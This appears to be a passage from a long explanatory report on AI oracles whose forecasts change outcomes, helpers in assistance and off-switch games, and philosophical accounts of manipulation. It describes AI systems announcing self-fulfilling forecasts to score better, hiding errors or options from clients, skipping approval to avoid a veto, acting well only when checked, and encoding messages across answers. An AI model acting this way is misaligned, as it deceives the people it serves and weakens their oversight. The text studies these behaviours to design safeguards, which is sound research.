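*q* − 1.5(*q* − 0.1)(*q* − 0.6)(*q* − 0.9)

Three forecasts of a bank run are self-consistent: 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the squared-error rule, an honest forecast of 10% has an expected penalty of 0.09. Announcing that a run is certain makes it 94.6% likely and has an expected penalty of 0.054, the lowest available. An oracle that maximizes its accuracy would therefore announce a certain run, helping to ruin a bank that would probably have survived the 10% forecast.

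### Other ways to score an oracle

An oracle could instead learn to announce the frequency that followed its last announcement, without trying to influence the next one. If it first announces a 90% chance of a petrol shortage, its next forecasts will be 74%, 64% and 59%, approaching 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures of this kind end at or near an honest forecast. The result may still be bad. In the bank example, the forecasts settle at 10% if they start below 60%, and at 90% if they start above it.

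For events with only two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues also show that special scoring rules can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as one likes, provided that the forecast's influence has a known limit. No rule can do this for three or more outcomes. One suitable rule for two outcomes pays

e^(*kq*) × (1 + *k*(1 − *q*)) if the event happens, and e^(*kq*) × (1 − *kq*) if it does not

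With *k* = 60, the oracle does best by announcing a 52.5% chance of a petrol shortage, and the true chance is then 51.5%. But correctly announcing that the event is certain pays about 10²⁶ times as much as correctly announcing that it is impossible, so the rule would be hard to use with real money. The rule also favours the highest self-consistent forecast, so the newspaper should apply it to the probability that the bank survives.

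In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds audits to a model with two outcomes and finds a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation.

Some questions have no accurate answer because the answer changes the outcome. Suppose a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections exceeds 50%. Distancing always works, and without it infections always spread. Any forecast above 50% then prevents the infections, while any other forecast lets them happen, so every forecast is wrong. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) solve this by asking for a separate forecast for each policy. The forecast "many infections without distancing, few with it" is correct whichever policy the government chooses. This works if the forecast affects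 infections only through the policy, and nothing else influences both the policy and infections.

Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can reward false answers. Suppose treatment A works for 60% of patients and treatment B for 5%. The client takes whichever treatment has the better forecast, and the oracle is scored only on the forecast for that treatment. If the oracle reports both figures truthfully, she takes A and the oracle's expected squared error is 0.24. If it reports that A never works and gives the true figure for B, she takes B and the expected error is below 0.05. Because she never tries A, she does not find out that its forecast was false.

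Rewarding the oracle for the client's recovery removes this incentive, because the false report cuts her chance of recovery from 60% to 5%. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a suitably scaled accuracy score to this reward also makes the oracle report the correct probabilities. But if the oracle can influence how healthy the client appears, it may gain by hiding a failure, like the painter with the damp wall.

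According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that a client can get accurate forecasts for every option if she chooses partly at random. She might follow the forecasts 95% of the time and take the other treatment 5% of the time, counting errors on rarely chosen treatments more heavily to make up for their rarity. A false forecast for treatment A then lowers the oracle's score, on average, as much as if she always chose A. However, she must knowingly take the worse treatment one time in 20. *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes instead that several oracles compete under a rule that lets each gain only when others lose. An oracle then gains nothing by making events easier to predict, because that helps its competitors too.

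Boeken and colleagues' other solution is to score only how far the forecast is from the true chance, without penalizing the oracle for unpredictable events. This takes more than one outcome. Suppose two similar towns read the same forecast of a petrol shortage, and what happens in one does not affect the other. Let *y* be 1 for a town that has a shortage and 0 for one that does not. The average value of

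(*q* − *y*₁) × (*q* − *y*₂)

is then exactly (*q* − *f*(*q*))². This penalty is 0 at the honest forecast of 0.5 and 0.04 at either extreme, so the oracle gains nothing by making shortages more predictable. The method does not work for events that happen only once. In the bank example it would also treat all three self-consistent forecasts as equally good.

### Predictions that hide their own mistakes

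King and Mertens ask what is wrong with self-fulfilling predictions apart from any bad outcomes they cause. Their main answer is that such predictions come true, so people don't look for mistakes behind them. They imagine police captains who receive daily forecasts of where crime will be high, without anyone knowing that a software bug has made the forecasts random.

| What the captain does with the forecasts | Recorded crime in the predicted areas | What she concludes |
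|---|---|---|
| Sends extra patrols there | High, because more officers record more crime | The forecasts are good |
| Rotates officers through these areas, with no extra patrols | The same as elsewhere | Something is wrong |
| Keeps officers away | Low, because few officers are there to record it | Something is wrong |

The first captain has no reason to check the software, and she may come to trust it more over time. If the data scientists then use her crime figures to improve the forecasts, the software learns from crimes that its own random forecasts led officers to find. It will keep sending patrols to the same places, now with data that appear to justify the patrols.

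Crime itself need not change in this example, because the extra patrols only change how much of it the police record. Similarly, a teacher who expects a pupil to do well might teach her better or just mark her work more generously. A forecast that affects only the measurement is as hard to detect as one that affects the outcome itself.

King and Mertens trace most such cases to what they call a process mistake, in which people treat something as independent of their own actions when it isn't. This makes it hard to hold anyone to account, since the data scientists can say they only made forecasts and the captain can say she only relied on them. Keeping forecasters apart from the people who use their forecasts, as some business advice recommends, makes the mistake harder to notice.

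A self-fulfilling prediction can hide errors even when everyone knows it is self-fulfilling. Doctors may withdraw life support from a patient in a coma because a test predicts a poor outcome. Suppose the test gives this result for 100 patients, 20 of whom would have recovered with continued support. If doctors withdraw support from all 100, they all die and the test appears right every time. King and Mertens argue that doctors should treat a record like this as no feedback at all. A controlled study in which doctors do not act on the prediction for some patients could expose the error, but people often need to act before such a study is feasible.

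### An investor whom others copy

In financial markets, one forecast can become both kinds of prophecy. Levmore's example is Warren Buffett, whose record is so good that other investors copy him. If he buys a share at $30, his purchase might raise the price to $33, and his followers then push it higher. His choice looks right, at least until the company reports its earnings.

Buffett's warnings can have the opposite effect. Suppose he avoids private equity (funds that buy companies whose shares are not publicly traded) because he thinks it will pay badly. The funds can choose from ten companies, with returns of 5%, 6% and so on up to 14%. If they have money for all ten, they earn 9.5% on average. If his followers withdraw half the money, the funds keep only the best five companies and earn 12%. The warning may have been correct when he gave it, but the return rose because people acted on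 it.

Levmore thinks investors who then lose faith in Buffett are making a mistake. If this happened often enough, they would learn to sell after a warning and buy back soon afterwards, and the effect would disappear. He offers this as theory and doubts that anyone could test it, since so many other things affect private equity returns.

If clients judge forecasters by simple counts of right and wrong forecasts, even an excellent forecaster has a reason to avoid warnings that people will heed. Levmore concludes that a forecast can test a forecaster's skill only if people ignore it or don't know about it, or if it concerns an event they cannot affect. The forecaster must also make several such forecasts and must not give different ones to different audiences.

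The last condition rules out an old swindle. A swindler writes to 1,024 people, telling half that a share will rise and half that it will fall. He then writes only to those who received the correct forecast, and splits them the same way. After ten rounds, one person has seen ten correct forecasts and may pay a great deal for the next. She remembers every forecast he sent her, but she is misled because she can't see what he told the others.

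### Rewarding only hidden answers

Levmore suggests testing forecasters in secret, and one design for AI oracles rewards them only for answers that are kept secret. According to *Joint Scoring Rules*, concern about oracles whose predictions affect outcomes began with Armstrong and O'Rorke in 2017. The first of their two proposed designs, the *counterfactual oracle*, answers as if nobody will read what it says.

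A client asks a question whose answer a machine can check later, such as the price of wheat next Friday. The oracle answers before anyone knows whether people will see its answer. A random device then hides the answer in, say, one case in 20. When it does, no person reads the answer, and on Friday an automatic system compares it with the price and gives the reward. In the other 19 cases, the client reads the answer and the oracle earns nothing. So

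reward = 𝟙(hidden) × accuracy

where 𝟙(hidden) is 1 if the device hid the answer and 0 if not. The effects that an answer has on its readers never enter the reward, so the oracle gains nothing by steering them.

Suppose the chance of a petrol shortage is 0.3 when nobody publishes a forecast. The counterfactual oracle does best to answer 0.3. But when drivers read that forecast, the chance rises to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38, so the answer is accurate only if nobody reads it.

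A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it can still be useful to someone who wants to know what to prevent. In 2014, a widely reported forecast projected a possible 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 if nobody did more to stop the epidemic. There were far fewer cases, but the forecast helped to set off the international response. This kind of forecast is less useful to a driver who wants to know whether there will be petrol after everyone has read it. Reading the forecast can also change events by accident, as it does in the petrol example, but the oracle has no incentive to choose answers for that effect.

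A client whose answer is hidden may ask again. With one answer in 20 hidden, she has a 95% chance of being able to read the second answer. The oracle is then rewarded for how well its hidden forecast matches a world where people have read another forecast from the same system. That world includes the effects of the forecast they read, so the oracle can again increase its reward by giving self-fulfilling answers. To prevent this, nobody may repeat the question, or ask a close variant, until the event is over. The client has to go without an answer one time in 20, so the design does not suit questions on which she must have one.

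Other oracles cause a similar problem. If one oracle's forecast is hidden while people read another's, the first oracle is rewarded based on a world that the second has influenced. Two independent devices that each hide one answer in 20 would hide both answers only once in 400 times. A single device could hide all the answers together, but whoever runs it would have to know about every oracle that people consult on the subject, including those run by other companies.

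The design must also check answers automatically, in a way the oracle cannot influence. Critics say this only moves the problem, because people would have to secure the checking system against a very capable oracle, and they can't inspect a hidden answer to see whether it interferes with the check. Defenders reply that the check can be extremely simple, such as subtracting the forecast price from a price obtained elsewhere. A simple check gives the oracle fewer ways to interfere, but it also limits the client to questions that a simple machine can score, which excludes questions such as whether she will be happy in a new job.

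The oracle must also aim only at the reward for the current question. If it aims at later rewards too, it can use an answer that people read to make next week's events easier to predict, even though that answer brings no reward itself.

The oracle learns slowly because it can earn a reward on only one question in 20. If the training counts the other 19 as failures, the oracle may learn to avoid good answers. Leaving those 19 out of training prevents this. The makers can also train the oracle on past events first, then use the hidden answers to keep it up to date.

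### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, can only pick an answer from a short list that people have drawn up in advance. People may read every answer, and the oracle is rewarded in the ordinary way. If it could write freely, it could search for words that would sway a particular reader, as the salesman with 20 scripts did, but it can't compose a message when it can only name one of eight chemical compounds.

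But the list doesn't remove the reward for self-fulfilling answers. If the newspaper's system could say only "run" or "no run", it would be right 94.6% of the time if it said "run" and 91.9% if it said "no run", so it would still announce the run. The design works better for questions about facts that the answer can't change, such as which of eight compounds kills a certain bacterium. The client can test the chosen compound in a laboratory before she relies on it.

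Every answer on the list must be safe to act on, and the client must be able to check the one she gets. She also has to be careful about asking many questions in a row. Ten answers from a list of eight can form more than a billion combinations, so together they might carry a message that no single answer could.

The same problem arises when she divides a question between two oracles. Suppose she needs one of 1,024 possible answers, and each oracle supplies half of it by choosing from 32 options. If she can check the first half before she asks for the second, she can stop if something is wrong with it. If she can check only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a harmful one. She should therefore split the work into parts that she can test separately. For example, she could split it into two independent experiments, but not into two halves of a chemical formula, because she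 cannot make the compound until she has both.

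## Helpers that share the client's goals and still hide information

The advisers, wish-granters and oracles in earlier sections hid or distorted information because they gained from something other than the client's welfare, such as a fee, her approval or a high score for accuracy. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, prove that even a helper with exactly the client's goals may do best by hiding information from her.

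In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI assistant act in the same world and receive the same payoff. Only the person knows which outcomes have high payoffs, so the assistant must learn her preferences from her actions. In earlier studies of these games, both players could see the whole state of the world. In the *partially observable* version, each sees only part of it, and the assistant's actions can change what the person sees. Each player follows a *policy*, a plan for what to do after any sequence of observations. A pair of policies is *optimal* if no other pair has a higher average payoff.

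### When hiding counts as interference

One signal is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first without knowing anything else about the state of the world, but not the reverse. A person who knows the exact temperature can report "warm" or "cold", but nobody can recover the exact temperature from that report.

An act is *observation interference* if some other act would have the same effects on the world and the same immediate payoff but give the client a more informative signal. The requirement of equal effects excludes ordinary trade-offs, such as skipping a report to finish a repair sooner.

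A client who knows the helper's policy can still work out accurate probabilities for what she can't see. Interference then makes her less certain but not systematically wrong, so Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception".

In the simplest example, a helper reveals bad news because it shares the client's payoff. It installs software on a remote machine that keeps no log unless the helper turns logging on first, and the installation works half the time. The client then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only if the installation succeeded and gets 0.5 on average. The helper shares that gain, so it turns logging on. By contrast, the assistant that Lang and colleagues analysed learned to hide its errors because its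 training rewarded it for how good its work looked.

Emmons and colleagues prove that a helper never needs to interfere with what its client sees if it has no private information, meaning that the client could work out everything the helper sees from what she sees. Suppose the two follow an optimal pair of policies in which the helper hides something. If the helper reveals it instead, the client can still act exactly as she would have if it were hidden, and they do as well as before. This argument works only if she can tell what the helper would have hidden, and she can't if the helper's decision depended on something that only it saw.

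### Hiding options to pass on what the helper knows

A client asks her computer for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics processors. Of the ten versions, only some are available, and only some of those work with her other software. A helper knows which ones work, but it can only remove versions from the list before she sees it.

Suppose a client has six versions to choose from and two of them work. If she picks one at random from the full list, she succeeds one time in three. If the helper removes the four that don't work, she always succeeds, even if she doesn't know that anyone edited the list.

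Each removal is interference, because the client would have learned more from the full list about which versions are available. But if she knows the helper's policy, she can learn from the edited list that every version on it works, which she couldn't learn from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition, for whole policies. A policy interferes if the helper could switch to another that has the same effects on the world and the same immediate payoff but gives the client a more informative signal, taking into account how the helper's acts depend on what it knows. By this definition, removing exactly the versions that don't work is not interference.

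A helper can also interfere under the second definition by doing nothing. If it knows that a door is locked, it could show the client this by trying the handle while she watches, which would leave the world unchanged. It withholds that information if it leaves the handle alone.

There is always an optimal pair of policies for the helper and client in which the helper does not interfere at the level of its whole policy. Free information cannot hurt a person deciding alone, and this result extends that theorem to two players with the same goal. If the helper can send the client unlimited free messages, there is also an optimal pair in which it doesn't hide any item, because it can tell her what it knows.

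Emmons and colleagues don't think messages solve the problem in practice, since reading them takes time and the client may not understand them. The theorems also guarantee only that good pairs exist, and no efficient method can find one for every game. *AssistanceZero* (2025) addresses assistance games with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, but its players act on the state of the world itself, so its helper cannot control what the person sees.

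### Misdescribing options to learn what the client wants

A client is choosing between two computers for a job today. Both are built around ordinary processors (CPUs), one made by Intel and the other by AMD. Later, her helper will have to choose for her between a CPU machine and one built around graphics processors (GPUs). She cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and a little about Intel versus AMD, but the helper knows neither preference.

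The client earns 1 today if she gets her preferred brand, and 10 later if the helper picks her preferred type. Suppose all combinations of preferences are equally likely. If the helper describes today's machines accurately, she picks her preferred brand and earns 1. The helper then has to guess her type, which earns her 5 on average, for an average total of 6. If the helper instead makes one of the machines look like a GPU machine, her choice reveals which type she prefers. She gets her preferred brand only half the time, but the helper always picks the right type later, so her average total is 10.5.

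This is interference under both definitions. The two could reach 10.5 without interference if she used her choice of machine as a code, with the first meaning "I prefer GPUs" and the second meaning "I prefer CPUs". But they would need to have agreed on the code, and she would have to ignore the brand she wants today. Emmons and colleagues consider such behaviour implausible. They prove that in some games every optimal pair requires either choices of this kind or interference, even if the helper can send the client messages.

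If messages can go both ways without any burden, she can state her preference and neither is necessary. In the example, this raises the total to 11. Emmons and colleagues reply that constant questions would be a burden when a helper has many decisions to make. But her preference in this example never changes, so one question would cover all later choices between GPU and CPU machines. Misleading her is better than asking only if the burden of that question on her exceeds 0.5.

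People may also be able to signal their preferences through ordinary choices, with no agreement in advance. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a person and a robot who are building one of two shapes from blocks, where only the person knows which. At one point the first shape requires the next block to go beside the others, while the second allows it to go either beside them or on top. A robot that assumes she is simply building treats "beside" as weak evidence. If it gave the first shape a probability of *b* before her move, it now gives it

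2*b* / (1 + *b*)

If *b* was 0.2, this is only 1/3, so the robot goes on to complete the second shape, and she can't stop it. A robot that expects her to make informative choices correctly takes "beside" to mean the first shape after one move, because she would have put the block on top if she had wanted the second.

She loses nothing by signalling here, because the informative placement is also a good one. In the example with the two computers, signalling means giving up the choice of brand, so a helper can't assume that she is doing it. Repeated dealings might help the two sides develop a code. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives methods that let an informed person and an uninformed assistant learn near-optimal joint policies over many rounds, provided both use the methods.

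### Simplifying a choice for someone who makes mistakes

The third reason to interfere can arise even when neither side knows anything the other doesn't. A client must add one of two options, called flags, to a command. One flag is worth 0 and the other is worth 1 or 7, with all four possibilities equally likely. The helper can give her the full manual, which lists the exact values, or a short summary, which shows only which flag is better. After reading the summary, she expects the better flag to be worth 4.

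The client makes mistakes according to the *Boltzmann* rule, a common model of human error:

P(act) ∝ exp(β × expected payoff)

The higher β is, the more reliably she picks the better option. With β = 1, the summary gives her an average payoff of

4 × e⁴ / (e⁴ + 1) ≈ 3.93

and the manual gives her

½ × 7 × e⁷ / (e⁷ + 1) + ½ × 1 × e / (e + 1) ≈ 3.86

Someone who never made mistakes would earn 4 either way.

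| What the client reads | Value of the better flag, as far as she knows | Chance that she picks the wrong flag |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, large difference | 7 | 0.1% |
| Manual, small difference | 1 | 27% |
| Summary | 4 | 1.8% |

Emmons and colleagues explain the result by saying that a complicated manual is easier to misread, but the manual's length doesn't enter the calculation. In this model, the client makes more mistakes when she thinks less is at stake. If she reads the manual, she learns when the choice hardly matters and becomes careless. The summary leaves this out, so she stays fairly careful. The example therefore supports hiding the manual only if people's mistakes follow this pattern, which the paper did not test on people.

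The gain is also less than 2%, and it disappears for a client who chooses almost at random. If β is below about 0.77, the manual is better. At β = 0.3, the manual gives her 3.41 and the summary 3.07, because she chooses well only when she knows that a lot depends on the choice. At β = 10, the two are nearly equal. So the helper needs a good estimate of how reliable she is.

Free messages can't replace the summary, since the helper has no private information to send. The theorem about whole policies doesn't apply either, because it assumes the client makes the best use of what she sees.

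### How much a helper should hide

Emmons and colleagues simulated another model, in which a client chooses one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two scores, both drawn at random between 0 and 1. The helper sees the second score of some or all products and counts any it can't see as 0.5. It then hides a fixed number of products, those with the lowest second scores. The client sees the first score of every product that remains.

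They ran 30,000 trials for each setting. When the client chose almost at random and the helper could see two scores, it did best to hide four of the products, in effect choosing for her. With a more reliable client, hiding too many wasted what she knew. For a client who always picks the best first score on show, the average payoffs can be calculated exactly:

| Products hidden | Helper sees no scores | Helper sees two scores | Helper sees all five scores |
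|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.333 | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| 1 | 1.300 | 1.352 | 1.383 |
| 2 | 1.250 | 1.333 | 1.417 |
| 3 | 1.167 | 1.292 | 1.417 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 1.208 | 1.333 |

A helper with no private information should hide nothing. One that sees two scores should hide one product, and one that sees all the scores should hide two or three. In the simulations, helpers with more private information also tended to hide more.

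### Acting without asking

A helper can also make a decision before the client learns that there is one. In the *off-switch game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), a robot can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person who may approve the action or switch the robot off. If she is rational and knows everything relevant, and asking her takes no time or effort, the robot loses nothing by waiting. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that the robot can lose by waiting if each side sees only part of the situation.

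In their example, a client wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs an old or a new system, and the helper knows whether the code it has obtained is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code pays 0, and running it pays as follows:

| System | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the helper always asks, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. She approves on the new system and refuses on the old one, for an average of 1. If the helper instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, she can infer from being asked that the code is new, and the average rises to 1.75.

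If the helper could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision with full knowledge, and they would average 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a helper that can pass on everything it sees can always leave the decision to the client. But a smaller improvement in communication can make the helper defer less. In some games, adding one more possible message changes a helper that always asks into one that almost never does.

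Giving the client more information can also make the helper ask less often. In a variant with three equally likely systems, the payoffs are:

| System | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

In this example, the client makes fewer decisions when she has more information, although her payoff rises. If she sees only the first digit of her system's number, the helper always asks. She approves when the number is 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average payoff of 1. If she sees the whole number, always asking would give an average of 7/6, but the helper can raise it to 4/3 by running code A without asking and consulting her only about code B.

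A client who ignores what she could infer from the helper's question can get a lower payoff when she learns more, which gives the helper a reason to keep her less informed. Garber and colleagues also caution that the payoff both sides maximize may not capture all of the client's preferences, in which case a helper that avoids her veto could be acting against what she wants.

Several later papers have extended the game. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) gives private information only to the human, while Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives it to both sides. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot plans to take an item from a high shelf and discovers that a bracket is about to give way. Going ahead would cost 840 on average, whereas with a sound bracket it would gain 430. The supervisor can't see the bracket and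 thinks that it is faulty with probability 0.3, so she expects

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49

and would let the robot proceed. She doesn't treat a question from it as a warning. Asking costs 100 and would change nothing, so the robot says nothing and probably brings down the stack. If both understood that it asks only when it has found a danger, she would stop it.

Over repeated jobs, the supervisor can learn of the danger from the first accident, because a job topples the stack or drops the item 90% of the time with the faulty bracket and never with a sound one. Alternatively, the robot can ask even though she will ignore the question this time, so that she takes it into account on the next job. With a discount factor of 0.9, Tong's formula implies that this policy beats never asking if the robot thinks there is at least a 13% chance that she would want it to stop.

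*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead gives the helper goals that deliberately differ from the client's. The helper's first priority is waiting for her decision, followed by keeping the off switch working, telling the truth and avoiding irreversible effects. Success at the task comes last, with too little weight to override the others. The helper therefore waits no matter how much the client knows. In the file example, they lose 0.75 on average as a result if it can't tell her about the code. But the helper gets the full score for truthfulness as long as it says nothing false, even if it leaves things out or says nothing at all.

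### Telling a loyal helper from a self-interested one

Apart from Nayebi's design, these results assume that both sides want exactly the same thing. Suppose instead that the helper in the product example, who sees all five of the second scores and hides two products, also earns a different commission on each product.

| How the helper chooses what to hide | Client's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Hides nothing | 1.333 |
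| Cares only about her payoff | 1.417 |
| Gives the commission and her payoff equal weight | 1.365 |
| Cares only about a commission unrelated to quality | 1.250 |
| Cares only about a commission that is highest on the worst products | 1.083 |

(In the third row, commissions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.) The client can still benefit from a helper whose goals differ slightly from hers. She gains a little even if the helper weighs its commission equally with her payoff, as long as the commission is unrelated to quality.

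She often won't know what the helper wants. Suppose it either shares her goal completely or cares only about a commission unrelated to quality. Letting it hide one product benefits her if she thinks the chance that it shares her goal is above 40%. The threshold rises to 50% for two products and 67% for three. She can therefore reduce her risk by limiting how many products it may hide.

The client can't tell a helper's motive from the edited list, because both kinds of helper show her three products and hide two. She can learn it from her purchases, but only slowly. If she learns each product's second score after buying it, and the helper is working for the commission, she needs about nine purchases on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 that it is. If the helper shares her goal, she needs about 14 to reach the same odds that it does.

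An outsider who can see the scores of the hidden products can tell much sooner whether the helper is loyal. A loyal helper always hides the two worst products. A helper that follows an unrelated commission hides those two only one time in ten, so it has a 1% chance of passing two checks. But a helper that knows when it is being checked can hide the two worst products then and follow its commission the rest of the time.

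Emmons and colleagues suggest that AI systems could tell users about any interference and let them override it. For the list of software versions, a button that shows the hidden entries would be enough, and the client would still benefit from the shorter list. The same button would defeat the trick with the two computers, because the client would see that neither is a GPU machine and go back to choosing by brand. For that trick to work, the helper could admit what it had done only after she had chosen.

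## When control over another person's information is wrong

A helper that disguises one of two computers to learn its client's tastes leaves her better off on average, but it misleads her. Many people would judge the helper less harshly than the salesman who calls a forgetful man again after every refusal, and some would excuse it altogether. Philosophers explain such judgements differently because they disagree about what manipulation is, so a provider who never lies can count as a manipulator on one account but not on another.

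### Four accounts of manipulation

Three cases show the differences. A fund adviser tells his client to buy on every good day and on some bad ones, and the client knows how often he does so on bad days. A provider erases a client's memory of refusing a proposal, then makes the same proposal again, and repeats this each time she refuses. A helper gives a client a list of software versions after removing those that won't work with her other programs, without telling her that any were removed.

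In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. They argue that it can cost people money but does deeper harm to their autonomy. By this test the fund adviser doesn't manipulate his client, because she knows both his rule and his motive. The provider who secretly erases refusals does manipulate people, and so does the helper, even though the shorter list is good for the person who receives it. Suppose someone's friends know that she would rather not drink that evening, and secretly arrange for her to come across articles about the calories in alcohol. On this account they manipulate her into doing what she herself thinks best.

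Klenk (2021) replies in *(Online) manipulation* that some manipulation happens in the open. In an example he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip, although she may see exactly what he is doing.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to stay hidden, it stops being manipulation when the target happens to see through it. Suppose the man with memory loss notices on the fourteenth call that the salesman's number appears 13 times on his phone. That call would then not be manipulation, although the salesman did the same thing as before. Klenk adds that requiring manipulation to be hidden encourages governments to educate potential victims instead of restraining manipulators. Education would do little for a man who can't form new memories.

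Robert Noggle explains manipulation by its effect on the client's mind. In 1996 he proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions each have an ideal, and that a manipulator tries to make them fall short of it. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters most for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. In his 2025 version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, manipulation works by inducing mistakes. This covers pressure as well as trickery, because giving in to nagging against one's better judgement is also a mistake.

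The adviser is a hard case for this account. After he says "buy", his client believes exactly what her evidence supports. But on days when the fund is a bad buy, he knowingly moves her away from the truth by making her more confident in it. He manipulates her on those days if the ideal for a belief is truth, but never does if a belief only has to fit the evidence.

The man who agrees to a roof repair he doesn't need has made a mistake. But suppose a client mistakenly refuses a good proposal, and the provider erases her refusal and asks again. This leads her to the right choice. She may wrongly believe that nobody has asked her before, which is a fault on Noggle's account, but only a small one. The account doesn't easily explain why the provider wrongs her by treating her refusal as if it had never happened.

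This account also distinguishes between the ways a helper can hide things. The disguised computer gives the client a false belief that determines what she picks, while the short summary that replaces a manual gives her none. The edited list may lead her to think that the missing versions are unavailable, but this error doesn't harm her. Barnhill proposes a similar account in which the faulty mental state must also be of a kind that typically works against the person's interests, or probably does in the circumstances, which would clear the helper that edits the list.

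Klenk argues that someone acts manipulatively if he tries to get a person to do, think or feel something and doesn't care whether his method reveals to her the reasons she may have for it. A helper that edits the list may care very much that her software works, but it still acts manipulatively if it doesn't care whether she can see why the remaining versions are better. Klenk applies this to parents and to officials who design choices for people's own good. He doesn't use "manipulative" to condemn, and he suspects that careless influence is often permissible, as with young children.

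The adviser is harder to defend on this account than on the others. He wants sales, and he would use a catchy tune instead of evidence if it sold more funds. But this client buys only if "buy" makes a good day likely enough, so he can't ignore what his messages reveal. Because she knows the rule, he has to give her reasons, even though he doesn't care about doing so. Whether that makes him a manipulator depends on whether Klenk's test applies to his general attitude or to how he chose this particular method.

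In *Defining Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) describes manipulation as influence that does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. He says there is no single definition, but that his covers many cases. His examples in *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, a summary of his book, include hiding crucial information and burying key terms in fine print.

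A person refuses after deliberating, so a provider who erases her refusal shows no respect for her capacity to deliberate. The adviser's client can take his rule into account, so her deliberation is about as good as her information allows. Whether the helper wrongs its client depends on what she wanted to decide for herself. Few people want to compare ten versions of a software package, but a client might resent a helper that hid half the houses for sale because it predicted she would like the others more.

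Klenk objects that influence is often harmless even when it doesn't engage deliberation, and that Sunstein's account relies on an unstated theory of which kinds of influence are appropriate.

| Account | Adviser whose client knows his rule | Provider who secretly erases a refusal and asks again | Helper that secretly edits the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
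| Inducing mistakes | Depends on whether beliefs must be true or only fit the evidence | Manipulation, less clearly if the proposal is good | At most a trivial case |
| Carelessness about reasons | Arguably manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation, unless the helper cares whether she sees the reasons |
| Disrespect for deliberation | Probably not manipulation | Manipulation | Depends on what she wanted to decide herself |

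The accounts agree about the provider who erases refusals, at least when the proposal is bad, and disagree most about the helper. The helper could largely resolve this disagreement by telling the client that it edits the list and letting her ask for the items it left out.

Openness does much less to excuse the provider who erases a client's memory of refusing. Suppose he says at the start of every call, "You have refused this four times, and I erased your memory of it each time." His influence is no longer hidden, but few people would think he had stopped wronging her. The philosopher Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself, but only when it infringes some other right. On her view, the first question is what right the provider infringes by erasing the client's memories, whether or not this counts as manipulation.

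Sometimes nobody intends the influence, as when an agency that rewards approval ends up with painters who cover leaks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem for software that tries out many versions of a web page and keeps the ones that sell most. Some versions may work in ways that people would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One response is that software can manipulate only in a looser sense. Another is to blame the designers for not taking enough care, which fits Klenk's account well.

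### Lying, misleading, withholding and erasing

Suppose a client's fund lost a fifth of its value last year, and her adviser wants her to buy more of it. He might tell her it made a profit last year, or say, truthfully, that it has made a profit in nine of the last ten years. He might not mention past results at all. If he had the power, he might erase her memory of the loss.

An adviser lies if he tells his client that last year was profitable when he knows it wasn't. In *Manipulation*, Sunstein quotes Arnold Isenberg's definition of a lie as a statement by someone who doesn't believe it and intends somebody else to believe it. Deception is broader and includes any way of intentionally causing false beliefs. In one of Sunstein's examples, a seller tells a naive buyer that a house has needed no repairs for ten years, although it will clearly need plenty in the next six months. The adviser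 also deceives his client if he mentions nine good years and expects her to conclude that last year was one of them.

Sunstein considers both lying and deception generally, but not always, wrong. He compares many liars and deceivers to thieves because they try to take people's money, time or votes without consent.

Withholding is different because people don't owe each other everything they know. A stranger on a train who has heard that the fund is failing may keep quiet about it, but a paid adviser may not. Patricia Greenspan similarly suggests that manipulation in general, when it is wrong, violates the terms of the relationship between the two people, which vary from one relationship to another. The adviser who follows a known rule also withholds what he knows on any given day, but his client has always dealt with him on those terms.

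Erasing a person's knowledge is wrong even between strangers, because it takes away something that person has. The stranger on the train has no duty to tell the client about her fund, but he does have a duty not to erase what she already knows about it.

Erasing people's memories usually deceives them too, because they assume they would remember an earlier offer, but it doesn't have to. In the tale of the three wishes, the hag tells the old man the truth about his first two. If he had believed her, he would have had no false belief about how many wishes he had made, but he still couldn't have recalled what he had learned or why he gave it up. Objecting only to false beliefs therefore leaves out part of what erasure does.

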